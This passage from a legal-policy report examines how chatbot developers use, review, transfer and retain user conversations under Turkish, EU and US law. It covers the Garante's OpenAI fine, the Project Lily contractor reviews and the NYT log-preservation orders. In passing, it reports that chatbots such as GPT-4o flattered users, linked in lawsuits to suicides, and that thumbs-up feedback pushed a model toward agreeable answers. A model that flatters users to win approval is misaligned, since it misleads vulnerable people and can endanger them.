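|---|---|---|
| The user sends her question to the developer | Probably not | Nothing, though the rest of the KVKK applies |
| The developer stores the conversation with the cloud provider | Probably | Standard contract between controller and processor |
| The developer sends a copy to the rating company in Kenya | Probably | The same type of contract, signed with the rating company |
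| The rating company passes the copy to Uganda | Probably | Standard contract between two processors |

The first step is probably not a transfer. As Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues explain, the by-law on transfers defines a transfer as a transmission by a controller or processor within the scope of the law, and an ordinary user is usually neither. The strict reading of the personal exemption would make this less certain.

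The later steps are debatable for a different reason, since the data are already outside Turkey when the developer sends them on. But the definition depends on whether the law applies to the sender, and Article 9 requires the same safeguards for onward transfers. The regulator has fined WhatsApp and Meta as well as Instagram, so foreign companies cannot assume the law does not apply to them.

A standard contract needs no approval from the board, but the companies cannot change its terms, and one of them must notify the regulator within five working days of signing. It must specify the categories of data, and the Turkish version prevails over the English one, according to the consultancy CottGroup. The rating company in Kenya would use the version for two processors, which Mondaq's *Standard Contract To Be Used For Transferring Personal Data Abroad* reproduces. The by-law, *The Procedures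 and Principles for the Transfer of Personal Data Abroad*, requires a processor with a duty to notify to do so whether or not the controller tells it to. The developer also remains responsible for what happens in Uganda.

The other safeguards are less practical here. Binding corporate rules, which the board must approve, cover only companies in the same group, so they would work if the developer employed its raters through a subsidiary. Unrelated companies can use a written undertaking, but it also needs the board's permission.

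The developer cannot rely on the user's consent for these transfers. Until 1 September 2024, explicit consent alone was enough, but it now supports only occasional transfers. EY's *Kişisel verilerin korunması* notes that the regulator's January 2025 guide to transfers does not count those made in the ordinary course of business as occasional. A developer that sends conversations to raters every week makes those transfers in the ordinary course of business.

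### Conversations from work

Employees can also start these transfers. The regulator's February 2026 guide, *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı*, discusses "shadow AI", meaning generative AI tools that staff use outside their employer's control. A bank employee might paste a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account to draft a reply. The bank is the controller of the data in the complaint, but it has no contract with the developer and may not know that the data have left Turkey. If the account's settings allow training, a rater abroad could read the complaint.

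If the bank buys the chatbot as a business service, the developer acts as its processor and the two can sign a standard contract. If the developer also trains its own models on the conversations, they also need the contract for transfers between controllers. The bank can avoid the second contract by prohibiting such training, as the law professor Cho Soo-young advises companies in South Korea to do.

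### Fines and enforcement

Turkish fines for 2026 range from 85,437 to 17,092,242 lira. The lowest figure applies to companies that fail to inform people about the processing. A developer that hid its use of raters but otherwise complied could be fined up to about 1.7 million lira. Under the GDPR's turnover-based ceiling, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million.

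Recent fines have been far below even the Turkish maximum. In September 2026 the regulator fined a restaurant company 1 million lira after hackers obtained the data of 505,337 customers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *KVKK'den müşterilerinin kişisel bilgilerini koruyamayan şirkete 1 milyon lira ceza*. That is about 2 lira per customer. Two months earlier, the regulator had fined a finance company the same amount after a lawyer complained about unsolicited text messages, according to Oruçoğlu's (2026) *KVKK'dan "izinsiz SMS" yaptırımı*.

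Article 15 lets the board halt processing or transfers abroad if a practice is clearly unlawful and could cause harm that is difficult or impossible to repair. This power is the more serious threat to a large developer. An order against transfers would stop the American developer from sending the conversations to its raters in Kenya. It could hire raters in Turkey instead, but it would still have to get the conversations to them without using a recipient abroad.

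The regulator does not appear to have taken any public action against an AI developer over training data, so it is unclear how strictly it would apply these rules. The closest recent case is a Competition Authority investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which opened on 2 November 2026 and is not about personal data. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google's AI-generated summaries* reports that the authority was concerned about news websites losing traffic and ordered interim measures.

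The law may change. The government planned to align the KVKK with the GDPR by the third quarter of 2026, according to EY's *2025 yılında dijital hukuk alanında yaşanan gelişmeler*, but it appears to have missed that date. In December 2025, presidential decrees authorised two public bodies other than the data protection regulator to regulate AI (Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026)). The regulator's head, Faruk Bilir, said on 30 November 2026 that Turkey needs an AI-specific law (Haberler's *KVKK Başkanı Bilir, Türkiye'de yapay zekaya özgü kanun gerektiğini söyledi* (2026)). Alignment with the GDPR could matter more to chatbot users than a separate AI law, because alignment could give them the right to object to training and expose developers to fines based on turnover.

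## ChatGPT: the Italian fine and the reviewers of real conversations

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, has gone further against a chatbot developer than the regulators in Turkey, Brazil or South Korea. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million over ChatGPT. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the decision that imposed the fine, is one of the few rulings anywhere on training with user conversations. A court in Rome has since annulled the decision without ruling on whether the Garante was right about the training.

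### The 2023 ban

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats instead of their own. The fault may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. The Garante opened an investigation, which soon extended to how OpenAI trained its models. On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

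On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users, and give both groups a way to object. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as a legal basis for training on their data, and instead choose either consent or legitimate interest and justify that choice. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, published an opt-out form and reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. ChatGPT then returned to Italy.

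### What the Garante found

The 2024 decision covered OpenAI's conduct up to the ban and its handling of an information campaign, one of the nine conditions the Garante had set.

| Violation | OpenAI's defence | The Garante's answer | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training at launch | The GDPR did not yet apply, and OpenAI later relied on legitimate interest | The GDPR applied from the launch | €9 million, together with the next two |
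| Poor information about training | The privacy policy, a pop-up and research papers explained it | The policy was vague, and the other sources could not replace it | See above |
| No age checks | The GDPR does not require them | OpenAI could not confirm the parental permission its own terms required | See above |
| Failure to report the data leak to the Garante | OpenAI told the Irish regulator within 72 hours | Ireland was not yet the lead authority | €320,000 |
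| Inadequate information campaign | OpenAI acted in good faith at short notice | OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with the Garante, and it reached too few people | €5.68 million |

The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, well below the 4% ceiling. More than a third of it was for the campaign, which consisted largely of newspaper advertisements and an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer. The Garante did not divide the €9 million among the first three violations, so it is unclear how much was for training without a documented legal basis.

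The Garante held that OpenAI could not show it had chosen any legal basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI started documenting its assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. The Garante did not hold that legitimate interest was the wrong basis for training on conversations.

OpenAI said it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service. The Garante replied that the law applies when a company offers a service to people in the EU, whether or not the company expects them to use it. A developer that releases a free test version to gather feedback therefore has to complete the balancing test before release. The Garante sent Ireland the question of whether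 legitimate interest was a valid basis, because OpenAI was still relying on it and by then had its EU establishment there.

OpenAI cited its privacy policy, two help articles and a pop-up as its notice to users. The policy listed purposes such as improving the services and conducting research. The Garante found this wording unclear because almost every online company improves its services, and users would not connect that purpose with fine-tuning a language model. The policy was also available only in English, and people signing up could not read it before entering their data.

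OpenAI said that since launch it had used a pop-up to tell users, before they began chatting, that AI trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems and that they should not share sensitive information. The Garante held that this information belonged in the privacy policy first, and that a pop-up or help article could only supplement it. It added that the information users received covered only their use of the service, not training, which is hard to reconcile with a message about AI trainers. Most people are more likely to read a short pop-up than a privacy policy, but the pop-up, as OpenAI described it, omitted the legal basis, the storage period and the right to object, so it could not have met the GDPR's requirements by itself.

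### How OpenAI prepared conversations for training

OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, and that it used user conversations later, in the stage it described as aligning the model with human values and preferences. At the hearing, it named reinforcement learning with human feedback as one of the techniques it used in this stage, to make harmful or inaccurate answers less likely.

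Before using a conversation, OpenAI separated it from the user's account and ran a filter to remove personal identifiers. People then checked that the labelled datasets contained no requests with identifying or sensitive information. The Garante counted the company's efforts to limit personal data in training as a mitigating factor.

A reviewer has to read a conversation to decide that it is too sensitive for the dataset, so the human check itself exposes private information. In the earlier example, the reviewer who excluded the French user's message would have learned that she had multiple sclerosis. The check would still keep her illness out of the model, through which many more people might have learned of it. A developer could reduce the exposure by having software reject the obvious cases and showing reviewers only the doubtful passages.

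OpenAI also told the Garante that by "de-identified" data it meant information that was not fully anonymous and was therefore still personal. By this account, the GDPR still applies to a conversation after the user's name has been removed.

### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Tribunale di Roma, the court of first instance in Rome, suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court accepted the first ground, that the Garante had no power to decide the case, and annulled the whole decision without examining the other nine grounds.

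The dispute was about timing. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act against it. It formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks before that recognition but did not reach a decision until November.

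The Garante argued that only continuing violations moved to Ireland. It reasoned that OpenAI's failure to identify a legal basis before the launch was complete on launch day, and so remained under Italian jurisdiction. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under that opinion, if a company creates its main establishment in the EU while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority, and the responsible regulator can change until there is a final decision.

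The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing violations. The court read "mainly" as a comment on how often the problem arises that did not exclude completed violations. It also saw a practical difficulty in the Garante's approach, because a regulator would have to decide whether a violation was continuing, which is part of the merits, before it knew whether it could hear the case. Other national regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

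A company can therefore end a national regulator's case by setting up in another EU country before the case is finished. It still has to comply with the GDPR, but it faces a different regulator, and the first one may have spent years on the investigation. The court noted some exceptions, including urgent provisional measures. Italy could in principle issue another emergency ban, though the GDPR limits such measures to three months.

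The Garante's findings on notice and legal basis no longer have legal force, but no court has rejected them. The Irish Data Protection Commission does not appear to have published a decision on the questions it received from Italy. The annulment did not reverse the changes OpenAI made in 2023, including the opt-out form and the switch to legitimate interest.

### The European taskforce on prompts

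The EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the several regulators investigating OpenAI. The taskforce's May 2024 report gave preliminary, non-binding views, but it deals with user conversations more directly than the EDPB's later opinion on AI models.

The taskforce wanted users "clearly and demonstrably informed" that a company may train on what they type, and said that informing them counts in the balancing test for legitimate interest. "Demonstrably" means that the company must prove it told them. It could do so by recording which notice each user saw and when, whereas a help page doesn't show that a particular user opened it.

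The taskforce also rejected the use of terms of service to make users responsible for the personal data they enter. A company that invites the public to type whatever they like has to expect personal data and comply with the law itself. OpenAI therefore kept its legal duties even when users ignored its warning not to share sensitive information.

### What the Project Lily reviewers do

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, sometimes after reading an entire conversation. The report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked documents and real prompts. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users at the time.

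One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Cox notes that plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame users' suicides on the sycophancy of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Another aim is to stop the chatbot from presenting itself as human. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), Tech Times UK's summary of the 404 Media report, gives some of the rules. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef" or claim to know what an experience is like.

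Reviewers also check whether the reply answers the question, and look for condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing. They flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. Separate teams look for threats of harm or self-harm. The work paid more than $50 an hour, but one reviewer described it as very rote and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. If reviewers apply conflicting rules, their ratings are less reliable, but the intrusion into users' privacy is the same.

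OpenAI can use ratings like these to evaluate a model or as preference data to train one. Cox describes contractors who are training ChatGPT to behave differently, while Tech Times UK presents the project as part of OpenAI's evaluation process. The GDPR applies either way, but if the company does both, it should tell users about both. The main difference for users is that an evaluation score can stay in a report, whereas preference training changes the model.

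### What the Privacy Filter removes and misses

Reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information from conversations before reviewers see them. It does this with Privacy Filter, an AI model it released on 22 April 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, OpenAI says the model can detect names, addresses, account numbers, private dates and other personal data. OpenAI's brochure *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* claims that the model detects far more than standard tools do.

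OpenAI warns on its page about the filter model that the filter can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI admitted to 404 Media that sensitive details can reach reviewers, and Tech Times UK adds that this is more likely in short chats.

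A short chat gives the filter little to work with. If a user writes only "Should I leave Florence?", Florence could be a city or a partner. Longer chats have the opposite problem, because they contain more details that the filter could miss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it catches each identifying detail 98% of the time and that its mistakes are independent. At least one detail would then survive in 2% of conversations that contain one such detail, but in about 18% of those that contain ten:

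$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

Real mistakes are not independent, since a filter that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it every time. Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If 300 reviewers each read 100 conversations a day, they would read 30,000 in total, nearly as many as the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison dataset. If 1% of those conversations still identified someone, reviewers would see 300 of them every day.

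The filter may also miss details that identify a person only in combination, and OpenAI adds to this risk by showing reviewers more than the conversation. Constantin reports that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Tech Times UK reports that the summary may also include hobbies and other background. A question about a rare disease may not identify anyone by itself, but it could when it appears beneath a profile that mentions a small town and an unusual job.

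Some of this information can help reviewers judge a reply fairly. ChatGPT can use its memory of a user when it writes a reply, so a reviewer who did not know that the user was a nurse might wrongly mark down an answer written for a nurse. But a reviewer judging advice about a spreadsheet formula does not need to know where the user lives. OpenAI could show only the memories that affected the reply, or let reviewers request the summary when they need it.

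### What users were told, and what opting out changes

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's policy also states that a limited number of authorised staff and trusted service providers may access user content for purposes that include improving its models. In its brochure, OpenAI promises to explain clearly and publicly how it trains and uses its models.

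A user who found the help page or read the policy closely could therefore learn about the reviews. But this notice is weaker than the 2022 pop-up, which appeared before the first chat and mentioned AI trainers, and the Garante found even the pop-up insufficient. In March 2024, South Korea's regulator advised six companies, including OpenAI, to warn users about human review on the sign-up page and the input screen. Google comes closer to following that advice, since its Gemini chatbot displays a line telling users that people review some saved chats.

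Users can opt out of training in their ChatGPT settings, and OpenAI tells them that it will not train on new conversations after they do. Opting out does not undo past training, and OpenAI does not promise to remove earlier conversations from datasets or review queues. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it.

An EU user's objection under the GDPR goes further than this setting because it applies to data OpenAI already holds, such as a conversation waiting for a reviewer, as well as to future chats.

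The exception for feedback is also doubtful under the GDPR, because a user who has opted out and then reports one wrong answer may not expect contractors to read the twenty messages before it. OpenAI could offer to send only the last reply.

In the United States, users have complained mainly about deception and missing consent. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were and let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* covers a separate proposed class action, filed in a federal court in California on 13 October 2026, that accuses the company of training on the data of millions of young users without valid consent. The United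 States has no general federal law like the GDPR that requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, so in the first case much may depend on what OpenAI led its users to believe.

### Reviewers at Meta and Anthropic

Human review is common in the industry. In August 2025 Business Insider reported on contractors who had reviewed people's conversations with Meta's AI. They worked through Alignerr and Outlier, which belongs to the data-labelling company Scale AI. They had seen users' names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and intimate accounts of their lives. One contractor, who reviewed thousands of chats a week, estimated that more than half contained personal details. Contractors also said they saw such details more often in Meta's projects than in other technology companies' projects.

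Meta responded that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, and instructs them how to handle any personal information they encounter. The contractor's figure is a personal impression from a few projects, so it can't be generalized to all chats with Meta's AI, let alone to ChatGPT. But it does suggest that contractors routinely saw personal details, and that any filter Meta used on these conversations was not working well.

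The best evidence about Project Lily would be a similar figure for conversations after filtering. OpenAI could have a separate team search a random sample of these conversations for remaining identifiers and publish how often it finds them. A regulator could also demand this test, since the GDPR requires the company to be able to show that its safeguards work.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does this for users who turn on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. This limits whose conversations reviewers can see, but users who turn on the setting may not realise that it allows people to read their chats.

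### Notice, minimisation and the reviewers' contracts

If Project Lily includes conversations from EU users, its weakest point under the GDPR is notice. A company must tell people why it uses their data and who receives it, or at least what kinds of recipients do. The EU's Court of Justice has held that this duty applies when the company collects the data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone, so the lack of usernames does not excuse OpenAI. OpenAI's reference to trusted service providers arguably names a kind of recipient, but few readers would gather from it that hundreds of contractors read and rate conversations. The Irish regulator also objects to information that is hard to find.

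The lack of clear notice also weakens OpenAI's claim to legitimate interest, which depends partly on what users expect. According to Tech Times UK, some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they tell it secret, so they do not expect a stranger to read it. OpenAI could change this expectation with a one-sentence notice next to the input box, though some users would then confide less in the chatbot or opt out.

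OpenAI has a stronger case on data minimisation. The 30,000 conversations a day in the illustration above would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic. The company also hides usernames and filters the text, and the EDPB would count both measures in its favour. The memory summary is harder to defend, because it can show reviewers details from chats unrelated to the one they are rating.

Sensitive data pose a bigger problem, because OpenAI cannot rely on legitimate interest to show a reviewer an account of an illness if the filter has left an identifying detail in it. OpenAI could avoid some of this problem by excluding medical and similarly intimate conversations from review, but flattery can do serious harm in those conversations.

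If an outside company employs the contractors, as the first American lawsuit alleges, that company is normally a processor, and OpenAI needs a processor contract with it. Contractors who work directly under OpenAI's authority do not each need such a contract, but they may use the data only on OpenAI's instructions.

OpenAI's Irish company has provided ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area since February 2024. If reviewers in North America read those users' conversations, OpenAI also has to justify transferring the data there. OpenAI says that access controls and confidentiality requirements apply to everyone who can see user content.

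The leak shows how hard it is to enforce such requirements. Cox saw internal documents and real prompts, so users' words had already reached someone outside OpenAI and its reviewers. The disclosure served the public interest by revealing a practice many users did not know about. But a contractor could also copy a conversation out of curiosity or malice, and the risk grows with each contractor OpenAI hires. OpenAI could reduce it by preventing reviewers from downloading text and by recording who opened each conversation.

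### Are real conversations necessary?

The best argument for reading real conversations is that they reveal faults invented prompts miss. Someone writing a test prompt for sycophancy might describe a terrible business idea and ask for an opinion. A real user may mention the idea casually, become more enthusiastic over thirty messages, and only then ask how to resign from their job. Each reply may look reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to read most of the conversation to notice that the chatbot never raised a doubt.

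User feedback cannot replace these reviewers, because people often enjoy flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A reviewer with no stake in the conversation can more easily notice when the chatbot is telling the user what they want to hear.

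This argument does not cover everything the Project Lily reviewers do. Software can count emojis and find most replies in which ChatGPT claims to be a chef, and contractors can check for condescension with questions they write themselves. The GDPR requires processing to be necessary for its purpose, so OpenAI should not cite the need to study sycophancy as a reason to show reviewers private conversations for simpler checks. It could give reviewers long conversations only when the task requires them, and use invented prompts for the rest.

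OpenAI could also ask users to volunteer conversations. Anthropic's approach suggests that a large developer can work with chats from users who have turned a setting on. But volunteers may not be typical. People who use a chatbot as a therapist could be harmed most by a sycophantic reply, but they may also be the least willing to let a stranger read their chats. A dataset without such conversations would do little to protect them.

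This gives OpenAI a real argument for using some conversations without consent, but it applies only to a small number of intimate chats, for which the legal obstacles are greatest. OpenAI could ask for explicit consent at the end of such a conversation, show the user the filtered text, and let them remove anything they did not want a reviewer to see. It would get fewer conversations, and perhaps miss the worst ones, but users would know who was going to read them.

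## Retention and deletion: Anthropic's storage period and the ChatGPT logs order

A developer can keep a conversation for years after a reviewer has rated it, and a user who deletes a chat may remove only one of several copies. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep some conversations with its chatbot Claude for up to five years. Three months earlier, an American court had ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

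### Anthropic's move to training by default

Until 2025, Anthropic left most consumers' conversations out of training. Its *Privacy Policy* (2024) allowed training on a chat only if its systems had flagged the chat for safety review, the user had reported it (for instance with a thumbs-down), or the user had opted in. An older Anthropic page, *How long do you store personal data?*, gave a storage period of 90 days for ordinary consumer prompts and ten years for feedback. The company later cut its default period to 30 days, according to its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*.

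Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced the new terms on 28 August 2025. They cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the coding tool Claude Code, but not business, government or education customers. New users choose at sign-up whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide, extended from 28 September. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

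Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a note from the law firm Goldfarb, describes training as the default, which users must actively refuse. These accounts are compatible, since a pop-up can require users to choose and still favour one option. Under the GDPR, a setting that is on by default does not count as consent. Anthropic's 2024 policy cited legitimate interest for training on de-identified data, and an opt-out fits that basis better. The default also affects human review, because the people whose chats Anthropic's reviewers may read probably include some who never noticed the setting.

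The main periods now are as follows, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and its page on model training.

| Conversation | Storage | Training |
|---|---|---|
| User allows training | Up to five years in the training pipeline, de-identified | Yes |
| User refuses training | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No, unless flagged or sent as feedback |
| User presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up to five years, including the entire conversation | Anthropic may train on it |
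| Safety systems flag a violation | Up to two years; the safety scores up to seven | Mainly for safety models |

The feedback rule is the most relevant to preference training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company separates the conversation from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other chats. But when a user gives feedback on only the last answer, Anthropic still stores everything before it in the conversation. If the old ten-year storage period for feedback still applied in 2025, the new terms halved it to five years.

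The five-year period covers only new or resumed chats. Because Anthropic may use the entire related conversation, someone who adds a line to a two-year-old chat apparently makes the older messages available too. Users can exclude a chat by using incognito mode. They can also delete a chat or turn the setting off, and Anthropic will then exclude the data from future training, but not from training runs already under way or models already trained.

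These rules still appear to be in force. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists a July 2026 revision that added details about connected apps and identity checks but did not change users' control over training.

### Is five years too long?

Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, Anthropic has to justify its storage period by the purposes for which it uses the data. It argues that longer storage supports model development and safety, including systems that detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless conversations. Work on both can take years. A developer may want to compare several generations of a model on the same data, and some forms of abuse are too rare to study in a month of chats. A developer can also trace a model's fault to the training data only if it still has that data.

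Preference data lose some of their value much sooner. A comparison records two answers from the chatbot of that time and is less useful for training a later chatbot that no longer writes such answers. The prompts stay useful for longer, so a developer could delete old answers and ratings when it retires a model and keep a sample of prompts. Safety systems need harmless conversations to learn what not to flag, but a recent sample might be enough. A single period of up to five years for coding sessions, medical questions and everything else is hard to defend unless the company regularly checks what it still needs.

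Anthropic's best answer is that it de-identifies the training copies it stores. If they were anonymous, storage limitation would not apply. But Anthropic also promises not to train future models on a chat the user has deleted. To keep that promise for a copy already in the pipeline, it must be able to match the copy to the chat, which makes the copy pseudonymised rather than anonymous. The promise is also narrower than erasure, because a company can stop training on a record and still keep it.

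### Six developers' privacy policies

Anthropic's change brought it into line with its competitors. In the Stanford-led study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They answered a fixed set of questions about each company's documents, based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and health and biometric information that users had disclosed.

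The study also found that some of the companies let people read chats for training purposes. In 2025, Google's privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot provided that chats selected for review would stay in a separate store for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. Google disconnected these chats from the user's account, which protects users but also makes it harder to find and erase a particular person's chats.

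Privacy policies are limited evidence of what companies do, because a company may do less than its policy allows or fail to keep its promises. King and colleagues found that the policies often lacked essential information, so readers could not always tell which was the case. The defaults seem to have changed little since then, so companies can generally still train on the chats of users who never change their settings.

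### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers also allege that people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying, so ChatGPT's answers are potential evidence. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting some of these answers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

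On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), applied even if a user had requested the deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it. OpenAI normally purges deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them with no fixed end date. Two weeks later, Wang told the company that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

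According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team and could use them only to meet its legal obligations, so the order gave it no extra training data.

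The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are more likely to delete the evidence. In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no proof, that they could sample the tens of billions of other conversations it already held, and that compliance would take months of engineering. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

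The dispute depended on whether deleted chats differ from the ones users keep. If they do, a sample of retained chats would miss the best evidence, and nobody can recover a deleted chat later to check. Otherwise, the publishers could have relied on that sample. A small random sample of deleted chats could have tested the publishers' theory with far less intrusion. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Wang considered it too early to decide on proportionality and sampling bias, and OpenAI had to keep everything in the meantime.

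OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The parties agreed to this in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also preserve logs from accounts linked to almost 90 listed web domains, mostly small news sites, wherever the user is, including in the excluded regions.

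Users in Turkey, Brazil and South Korea got no such exclusion, although their laws also provide for deletion. OpenAI may still hold a copy in its legal archive of a chat that a user in Turkey deleted in June 2025, though it no longer has to keep chats deleted by users in France.

### Twenty million conversations for the publishers

The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million. Anderson Kill, a law firm, says these dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary chats. The publishers therefore did not receive the chats that OpenAI had preserved under the May order.

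ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those, but Wang rejected this. Logs that reproduced no articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang found sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and a protective order restricting the use of evidence in the case. OpenAI has since complied, and says it designed its access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

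The sample of 20 million conversations was at most about a thousandth of the logs, but it contained more than 600 times as many conversations as the InstructGPT comparison dataset had prompts. Even if only 0.1% of the conversations still identified someone, the publishers' lawyers and experts would have access to 20,000 such conversations.

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

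### A duty to keep and a duty to erase

American courts expect parties to a lawsuit to preserve evidence and can penalise those who lose it. OpenAI had European users and was party to an American lawsuit, so that duty and the GDPR's rules on erasure applied to the same chats.

Article 17 of the GDPR contains two exceptions to the duty to erase data that might have helped OpenAI. The first covers data that a company must keep under a legal obligation, but only obligations under EU or national law count, so an order from New York does not qualify. The second covers data necessary for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims. It can apply to foreign lawsuits, and it gave OpenAI its best argument that keeping the logs was lawful. Necessity is easy to show for a chat that reproduces a Times article, but much harder to show for every recipe and medical question that Europeans deleted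 over several months.

Article 48 of the GDPR also limits disclosure. A foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, unless the company has another ground for the transfer under the GDPR. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that American courts may order a party to produce evidence even if another country's law forbids it, after weighing the interests of both countries. Dataconomy reports that Stein rejected OpenAI's argument about the GDPR and pointed out that its terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. A company may inform users through such a term that their data could be kept, but the term cannot waive their right to erasure.

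A developer can reduce this conflict by storing less data. The May order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because there was nothing to preserve. A company that stores every chat for five years in case it needs them for training is also storing potential evidence.

### From the stored chat to the reward model

Suppose the French user in the earlier example deletes her chat about her illness and Marc's debt after the developer has trained on it. The developer can remove the chat from her history at once and from its main servers within weeks. Removing it from backups takes longer, and a legal hold can stop the deletion.

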